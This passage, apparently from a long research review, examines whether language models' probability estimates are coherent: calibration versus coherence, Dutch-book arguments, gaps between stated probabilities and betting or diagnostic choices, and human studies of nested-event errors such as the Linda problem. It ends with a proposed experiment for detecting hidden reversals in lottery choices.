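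The residual doesn't show which answer to change. When the direct and implied answers were more than 0.5 apart, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Over all questions, the implied answer was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model, so replacing direct answers with implied ones isn't a good general rule.

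### Calibration does not guarantee coherence

Matta and colleagues give an example of a calibrated but useless forecaster. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence has zero calibration error. But its reported confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and it would give 60% to each of two answers that can't both be right.

The main experiment measured the confidence of one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, in three ways. In the first, the model stated its confidence in an answer. In the second, it judged the answer "true" or "false", and the researchers read the token probabilities. In the third, which they call SliCK, it answered the same question 16 times, and they counted how often each answer appeared.

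To be coherent, the stated confidences for different answers to the same question should add up to 1, but they missed this total by 5.1 on average. A model would miss by about this much if it gave six different answers in different sessions and was almost certain of each.

The same stated confidences violated monotonicity only 4.9% of the time, compared with 31% for SliCK, but this doesn't mean that they were more coherent. Most were close to 100%, and two answers of 100% always pass a monotonicity test. A coherence test that includes only nested events can therefore give extremely overconfident answers a good score. As the previous section explained, some of SliCK's violations may also reflect mistaken beliefs about the first step of a question, which needn't be incoherent.

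The experiment is weaker evidence that *calibrated* methods are incoherent, because none of the three methods was well calibrated. Their calibration errors, where zero is perfect, were 0.778 for stated confidence, 0.700 for token probabilities and 0.251 for SliCK. The constant 60% forecaster shows by logic alone that a calibrated method can be incoherent.

Smaller tests on 200 questions per task show that calibration can improve whether or not coherence does. Asking Llama-3-8B to think step by step lowered SliCK's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. It also brought the model's confidence in two-step answers closer to the product of its confidences in the steps, cutting the average gap from 0.244 to 0.144. A version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on human feedback was slightly better calibrated than the original, but its average gap was 15% larger.

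Training could target incoherence directly. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a companion paper by Matta, Naphade and Zou, describes a method that penalises a model when a bettor could build a Dutch book from its answers. They report that it improved coherence more than training on Brier scores did, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data.

### Does the architecture make incoherence inevitable?

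Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no amount of training can completely eliminate this incoherence. A language model writes the number that is most likely to come next, or samples one at random, rather than writing its average estimate of the probability. Numbers chosen this way needn't be coherent.

His example has two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model's token probabilities reflect three hypotheses about how likely the events are:

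| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. The most likely answer to a question about A or B alone comes from Hypothesis 1. But Hypotheses 2 and 3 agree that "A or B" has a 30% chance, and together they outweigh Hypothesis 1. The model therefore answers 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", which violates additivity. It also violates monotonicity, because B implies "A or B" but gets a higher probability. If each bet pays $100, a bettor could sell the model bets on A and B for $70 and buy a bet on "A or B" from it for $30, making a certain profit of $40.

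Goldstein acknowledges that the argument needs two assumptions. The first is that token probabilities are *semantically coherent*, meaning they reflect consistent views about the events themselves. The second is that the model is uncertain enough about which number to write. If one hypothesis had more than half the weight, its number would be the most likely answer to every question and the conflict would disappear. Goldstein expects the uncertainty to remain because training rewards models for spreading probability over the many ways a text could continue.

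This second assumption looks doubtful for GPT-OSS-120B. If 95% of its answers were identical in five separate sessions, it usually assigned nearly all its probability to one number, yet its answers to different questions still conflicted. Goldstein's mechanism can't explain most of that incoherence, but a repeatable mistake such as a miscount could.

Under this mechanism, a tester could remove the conflict by sampling many answers and averaging them, because the weighted averages in the table (21%, 25% and 46%) are coherent. Averaging made only a modest difference for GPT-OSS-120B, which again suggests another cause, but it might help more with models whose answers vary a lot between sessions.

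The near-coherent results show that the remaining incoherence can be very small. They don't refute the claim that language models can never be *ideally* rational, since the average gap is still 1.5 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models all generate text from token probabilities, so the architecture they share can't explain why their arbitrage profits differ by a factor of about 100.

Goldstein exempts answers given in a single conversation, where the model can see what it has already said and choose the next number to match. We would therefore expect the near-zero profit when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together.

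A model might also contain coherent probabilities that don't appear in its written answers. Zhu and colleagues trained a second network to extract probabilities from Gemma-2-9b's internal activations. On new dice events, the sum of the extracted probabilities for an event and its complement differed from 1 by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.14 for the stated probabilities. But the training method was designed to make these pairs sum to 1, and the extracted probabilities had a slightly larger squared error than the stated ones. Goldstein doubts that such internal numbers would count as beliefs unless they led to coherent actions.

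He makes a similar argument about choices. Suppose a model gives the preference order A > B > C a weight of 0.4, and gives B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A a weight of 0.2 each. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a 60% chance. If it always makes its most likely choice, its preferences are circular.

Coin lotteries would change the conflict in the table but not remove it. If the model drew one of the three hypotheses in each session and compared that hypothesis's probability for the event with the lottery's chance of winning, it would choose the event half the time when the lottery's chance equaled the median of the three probabilities. The medians are 20% for A, 20% for B and 30% for "A or B". These still violate additivity, but "A or B" no longer ranks below B, as it does when the model is asked directly.

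## Whether bets reveal incoherence that direct questions miss

Studies of language models have found many conflicts between probabilities and choices, but most of these conflicts don't show that bets reveal anything new about coherence. The table gives invented results for three models asked about tomorrow's rain.

| Model | Stated, at least 10 mm | Stated, at least 1 mm | Matching, at least 10 mm | Matching, at least 1 mm |
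|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 35% | 45% | 38% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 45% | 38% |

Model A's choices disagree with its stated probabilities, but both rank the wider event higher, so neither violates monotonicity. Model B's choices and stated probabilities both violate it, so a few direct questions could have revealed the fault. Model C states its probabilities in the right order but bets as if 10 mm of rain were more likely than 1 mm.

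Only Model C's bets reveal incoherence that direct questions miss. Its choices contain a *hidden reversal*, in which the lottery choices rank a nested pair in the wrong order but the stated probabilities rank it correctly. If the lottery choices were not additive, that would be weaker evidence of incoherence, because an ambiguity attitude can cause this even when the beliefs are coherent.

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that tests language models for hidden reversals, but the search was brief and may have missed one.

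*From Prompts to Posteriors* comes close to testing this, because it combines nested events with Dutch books. The researchers built related events around forecasting questions, such as whether a Spider-Man film would get at least 95% on Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each: an event can't be more probable than one that contains it (monotonicity), the probabilities of a full set of exclusive outcomes must add up to 1, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B answered each question in a separate chat. For almost every combination of model and rule, their answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios.

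However, the researchers never offered the models a bet. They calculated the Dutch books from the models' stated probabilities, assuming that a model would buy or sell bets at those prices. A model whose choices don't match its stated probabilities might refuse some of those bets. Their yes/no test also counts tiny conflicts, so random variation may account for some of the violations. Still, the result suggests that direct questions in separate sessions already expose many conflicts, leaving fewer for bets to reveal.

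### Choices that disagree with stated probabilities

Suppose a doctor says that a patient has a 30% risk of heart disease but treats the patient as if the risk were 60%. An observer who doesn't know the doctor's values can't tell whether the doctor misreported the risk or cares unusually strongly about avoiding a missed case.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that don't require knowing a model's values. They used diagnostic tasks about heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. In one session, a model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

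One test is whether a model's actions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, diagnoses 50 of them and clears the other 50. If 25 of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only five of the cleared ones do, the diagnoses distinguished between patients who had been given the same probability. If the 30% had reflected all the information the model had, its diagnoses would not have helped to predict who was ill.

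All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers trained one program to predict the condition from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error.

The other test is whether the model's actions change with its stated probability as they should. As that probability rises, the model should shift toward actions worth relatively more when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and searched for values of the three actions that would put every shift between neighbouring groups in the expected direction. The *margin* is the smallest shift under the most favourable values. A negative margin means no set of values can explain the choices.

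| Model | Reduction in error from adding the action (95% interval) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 |

The margin was clearly positive in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly negative in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. The other six were compatible with zero. So the models' actions mostly followed their stated probabilities, even though those probabilities left something out.

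A model's action can add information to its direct answer without revealing a hidden belief. If the model rounds its answer, or gives a slightly different number in each session, its action provides a second estimate based on the same evidence, and that alone will improve the prediction.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent. They compared a model's probability for a patient with the average it implied across the possible values of a missing attribute. The gap was usually larger than for a standard statistical program, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. A close match between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions is therefore poor evidence that the probabilities are coherent.

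#### When payoffs change the probability

A choice can contradict an earlier stated probability because the model has changed its estimate or because it has applied the payoffs wrongly. A later study by an overlapping team, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measures the two problems separately:

- *Belief distortion* is the distance between the probability a model states from the evidence alone and the one it states after seeing the payoffs.
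- *Decision error* is the share of choices that contradict the probability stated in the same reply.

One of the study's cases is a student who has failed every course so far. Supporting a student who would have stayed anyway costs 100, and failing to support one who drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability of dropping out, support has the lower expected cost when 100(1 − p) < 1,000p, that is, when p is above about 9.1%. Suppose a model estimates 60% from the evidence alone. In a fresh session that mentions the costs, it estimates 40% and decides against support. Its estimate has fallen by 20 points, and its choice is also a decision error, because 40% is still far above 9.1%.

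The researchers tested six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They described 200 cases, each with five pairs of costs, in eight framings, including insurance, trading and betting. The evidence for a case never changed, so a consistent model should have given the same probability every time.

Some movement was inevitable because the models' answers varied at random. The reference probability was the average of five replies, while the later one came from a single reply. If σ_A is the standard deviation of the earlier replies and σ_C that of the later ones, noise alone produces an average distance of

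floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

When both standard deviations are 0.05, the floor is about 0.044. The *excess* distortion is √(distortion² − floor²), or zero if the distortion is below the floor.

The researchers then trained each model to repeat the probability it had given based on the evidence alone and to choose the action that probability implied. The training rewarded consistency and did not use the true outcomes.

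| Type of answer | Decision errors | Excess belief distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer, before training | About 25–50% | 0.16–0.24 |
| Short answer, after training | Lower for every model, but still 16–43% on unfamiliar payoff structures | 0.02–0.12 |
| Written reasoning, before training | 5–8% for three models, 15–50% for the rest | 0.10–0.27 |
| Written reasoning, after training | Below 2% for the same three models on familiar framings | Lower for four models, with little or no gain for Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B |

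The ranges for written reasoning before training also include some results from prompts with a worked example. Three models that reasoned in writing did worse on unfamiliar payoff structures after training than before, so they had partly learned the training formats instead of the general rule.

Belief distortion could make the lotteries reverse an order that direct questions get right, if mentioning a prize raised a model's probability for a narrow event more than for the wider event containing it. If both probabilities shifted by the same increasing function, their order would stay the same. Yamin and colleagues didn't ask about nested events, so their results can't show which of these happens. Their results may also not apply to bets with equal prizes, which don't require the arithmetic their payoffs did, or to larger models, which may be more stable.

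#### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found larger conflicts when models bet in prediction markets. They asked seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Then they told each model the market's probability and let it bet. A model that gives a probability of 70% should bet on "yes" if the market's probability is 60%, and on "no" if it is 80%.

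No model bet on the side implied by its own probability more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time. Most models could handle the betting task, though. In a warm-up, market odds implied a 25% chance that a fair coin would land heads. A bettor maximising average winnings should put all of a $100 budget on heads, and one maximising the average logarithm of wealth should bet (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or one third of it. Every model except Gemma 2 chose the correct side in all versions, though some bet the wrong amount.

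One possible cause of the conflicts, which the coin warm-up doesn't test, is that models revise their estimates after seeing the market price. A market price gives no new information about a fair coin, but the price on a forecasting question reflects what other people think. A model might say 70%, see that the market says 60%, lower its own estimate to 55% and bet on "no". It would still be following the researchers' instruction to bet in line with its beliefs. Coin lotteries avoid this problem because the lottery's chance of winning contains no information about the event.

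*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap in experiments without market prices. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining to answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The models kept answering even when the penalties for errors were very large, although their stated confidence was informative enough to show which questions to skip.

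These results contrast with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict the choices of highly capable models well. The difference may come partly from what was measured. A model's stated probabilities and its actions can rank cases in the same order, which is enough for good predictions, even if the model uses the wrong threshold for acting.

#### Bets that are only numbers

Some experiments call a stated probability a "bet". In Prasad and Nguyen (2025), *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, two models debated each other and each bet on its own victory with a number from 0 to 100. Only one side could win, so the two probabilities should have added up to 100%. Yet both sides often bet more than 75, even when a model was debating a copy of itself. The models' private reasoning before each bet also sometimes implied a different confidence from the number they announced.

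These bets had no odds, and the models didn't choose between alternatives. Prasad and Nguyen therefore give evidence that a model's stated number can differ from its reasoning, but not that its choices can differ from its stated number.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) let models bet at even odds on how other models would perform. A large stake may signal confidence, but it doesn't translate into a probability, because a bettor who wants to maximise average winnings at even odds should stake everything whether the chance of winning is 51% or 99%.

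### Choices that conflict with one another

A model's choices can conflict with its stated probabilities and still be consistent with each other. In the prediction-market experiment, Pal and colleagues found a correlation of around 90% between the sides a model chose when maximising average winnings and when maximising the average logarithm of wealth. The models were following fairly stable rules, though not the ones implied by their stated probabilities. This is weak evidence about coherence across events, because each comparison involved two bets on the same question.

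Evidence of inconsistent choices comes mainly from lotteries with stated probabilities. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models often changed their choice when the options swapped places, and one model in Wang and colleagues' experiment switched its choice back and forth as the lottery improved. Neither experiment involved bets on nested events.

There is some reason to think that a model's choices could be less rational than its probability estimates. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, most of them now at least two years old, ten questions that reveal biases in people's beliefs and six that reveal biases in their preferences. Newer and larger models were more rational on the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally. On the preference questions, newer and larger models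 tended to be less rational. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer, which departs from expected utility theory, to four of the six, while Claude 2 gave it to one.

A bet might therefore introduce biases that a question about probability avoids. But the preference questions included choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount, which depend on attitude to risk. Attitude to risk doesn't affect a choice between two bets with the same prize. Ge and colleagues also found that more recent reasoning models come close to maximising their expected payoff.

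A model can choose incorrectly between nested statements even when no prize is offered. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original version, but chose the narrower statement in all 500 responses to an edited version, with an average confidence of about 95%. Swapping the order of the two answers never changed its choice.

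Jev chose between statements rather than between bets, and its choice doesn't show what probability it would have given each statement separately. The result is more useful as a warning that asking the same question hundreds of times can't show how a model handles nested events in general, since an edit can change the error rate from 0% to 100%. Jev may also have succeeded on the original because it was familiar with a famous problem.

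### What people do when they bet on nested events

Psychologists have compared people's probability judgments with their bets on nested events. The best-known example is the Linda problem, in which 85% of participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", according to Piermont and Zuazo-Garin. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman also asked people which of the two statements they would bet on for a chance to win $10. A little over half chose the narrower one, so betting reduced the error but left it common.

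Another problem in the same paper had known probabilities. A die with four green faces and two red ones is rolled 20 times, and the participant wins $25 if a chosen sequence appears. About two-thirds of participants chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so the shorter one appears whenever the longer one does. The extra green seems to have made the longer sequence look more typical of a mostly green die.

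In 1993 the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter published an experiment on nested categories, such as Brazil and South America. Participants read a short description of a person and ranked seven categories. One group ranked them by the probability that the person belonged to each category, another by their willingness to bet on it, a third by which category they would predict, and a fourth by how well it suited the person. People in all four groups were equally likely to rank a category above the wider one containing it, so betting did not reduce the error. Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that people were judging how well the description resembled the category.

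In 2002, Ashley Sides and colleagues used bets and unambiguous conjunctions to try to rule out two misunderstandings. Participants might not use the word "probability" in its technical sense, or might think the wider statement excludes the narrower one. One item compared a fall in teenage smoking in Texas with the same fall combined with a rise in the cigarette tax. People preferred the conjunction as often when they bet as when they judged probabilities.

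These experiments don't support the idea that bets expose more errors than direct questions. Betting produced fewer errors in one case and about as many in the other two. However, even when the totals are equal, bets can expose errors that direct questions miss. Suppose each method reverses 30 of 100 nested pairs. The bets reveal nothing new if these are the same 30 pairs, but they reveal 30 more errors if the pairs are all different. Bar-Hillel and Neter's participants each used only one way of ranking, so their experiment can't show whether the two methods reverse the same pairs.

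Von Gaudecker and colleagues' survey of Dutch adults is a closer human example. The average estimates ranked nested stock-market events correctly, but some lottery choices reversed the order. Some of these reversals may show incoherence that direct questions miss, but the estimates are group averages and concern the past rather than the future. If the reversals were random errors, a person might not repeat them in the next set of choices.

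#### Failing to see the implication

People who reverse a nested pair may not have noticed that one event implies the other. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that this can lead to a worse mistake than a reversal, which is choosing a bet that pays less in every possible case. Consider two bets on Linda:

- Bet f pays 4 if she is a bank teller and 2 if she is not.
- Bet g pays 3 if she is a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist, and 1 if she is not a bank teller.

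Someone who understands the statements sees that f always pays 1 more. But suppose someone reads "bank teller" as excluding feminists. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, this person thinks she counts as both "a bank teller and a feminist" and "not a bank teller". Bet f then pays 2, while bet g might pay 3 or 1. If this case seems likely enough, the person can justify choosing g.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin distinguish two ways of correcting such mistakes. A person can learn a fact that rules out some possibilities, or realise that an implication holds, which requires no new evidence. Someone who realises that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller rules nothing out, but starts to count feminist bank tellers as wins for a bet on "bank teller".

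This distinction may explain why models are more coherent when they answer related questions together. A query only about whether a bridge will reopen by December doesn't bring up June. A prompt that mentions both dates may make the model more likely to include the chance of reopening by June in its December estimate. But the model might also be adjusting its later answers to fit the earlier ones. A tester can separate these explanations by mentioning both events and asking about only one, so that the model has no earlier answer to match.

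### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal, not a published protocol. It compares a model's stated probabilities with its lottery choices for the same events. The measure is how often the lottery choices reverse the order of pairs of events that the stated probabilities rank correctly.

The tester starts with 60 chains of four nested events. One chain could be at least 1, 5, 10 and 20 mm of rain at one weather station, and another could be the same bridge being finished by each of four dates. Each chain contains six nested pairs, so the 240 events provide 360 pairs. The tester should write new events instead of adapting famous problems that a model may have seen in training.

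| | Stated probabilities | Lottery choices |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | One event per session, with 20 sessions per event | One choice per session, with about 80 choices per event |
| Joint sessions | All four events in a chain in one session | Choices about all four events in one session |

The tester runs each cell twice to measure how much the results change by chance. At these rates, one round of separate sessions takes 4,800 calls for the direct questions and 19,200 for the lotteries.

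All prompts should begin with the same description of the bet, including its $100 prize. In the direct version, the model then estimates the probability that the bet will win, and in the lottery version it chooses between the bet and a coin lottery. Small differences in the introduction can affect coherence. Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasts for the next day were more coherent when they introduced the task by asking the model to consider the next three days instead of the next two.

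Three additions would help to explain any reversals:

- *Known-chance controls.* These are chains such as "the winning ticket is between 1 and 10" and "between 1 and 25", out of 100. The nesting should be obvious, since Tversky and Kahneman's die problem shows that even events with known chances can be confusing.
- *A prompt that mentions both events but asks about one.* This tests whether the model reverses pairs because it doesn't notice the implication.
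- *A version that asks for a choice and a probability in the same reply.* This lets the tester calculate belief distortion and decision error, and so find out whether the prize changes the model's estimate or the model chooses against it.

The tester should run the whole experiment both with and without reasoning, because a model that writes down a probability before choosing a bet is in effect answering a direct question.

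#### Counting the hidden reversals

The main analysis uses the separate sessions. The tester averages the first round of stated probabilities and keeps the pairs in which the wider event's average is at least 5 points higher. A hidden reversal occurs when the lottery range for the narrower event lies entirely above the range for the wider one. The noise floor comes from running the lotteries twice on the same event.

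Suppose 200 pairs qualify and the lotteries reverse 30 of them, or 15%. If 16 of 200 repeated measurements of the same event produce a false reversal, the noise floor is 8%. The excess is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13 if the measurements are independent. Pairs from the same chain share events, so the measurements aren't fully independent, and the tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole chains.

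The floor should be much lower if the lotteries are precise. In the earlier rain example, 80 choices gave a matching probability with a standard error of about 0.02. With errors of that size, noise would put the estimates for two events in the wrong order about 4% of the time if their true matching probabilities were 5 percentage points apart, and about 0.02% of the time if they were 10 points apart. Differences in wording would add to these error rates, so the tester should use several descriptions of each event.

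The second round of direct questions is needed because some pairs will qualify only by luck in the first. If a model's stated probabilities for two events vary a lot and have almost the same average, the first round might put the wider event 5 points higher and the second might put it 5 points lower. Lotteries could reverse such a pair too, but repeating the direct questions would have revealed the same problem. If the second round reverses six of the 200 pairs and the lotteries reverse 30, the lotteries are revealing far more than repeated direct questions do, although the tester still has to allow for noise in the lotteries.

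#### What the results would mean

Bets would reveal incoherence that direct questions miss if the rate of hidden reversals were clearly higher than both the noise floor and the rate of reversals in the second round of direct questions. The result would be convincing if it held across several wordings and the known-chance controls produced hardly any reversals. It would be even stronger if the model reversed the same pairs when the tester repeated the lotteries, because random errors would usually affect different pairs each time.

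We can conclude that bets reveal little or no additional incoherence only if the confidence interval rules out an excess of more than a few percentage points and the model passed the controls. A nonsignificant difference alone is not enough. If the controls or the comparisons are too noisy, the experiment is inconclusive.

| Other possible result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model also reverses the known-chance controls | It mishandles the lotteries |
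| Reversals disappear when the prompt mentions both events | It doesn't notice the implication when it sees only one event |
| The probabilities stated alongside the choices are in the wrong order | The offer of a choice changes its estimates |
| Those probabilities are in the right order, but the choices are not | It doesn't apply its estimates when choosing |
| Reversals occur only without reasoning | Its quick choices are less coherent than its considered ones |

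The tester should also count the pairs that the model ranks correctly in lotteries but reverses in its stated probabilities. Only direct questions reveal these errors. If the Linda results carry over to language models, they could be more common than the errors that only bets reveal.
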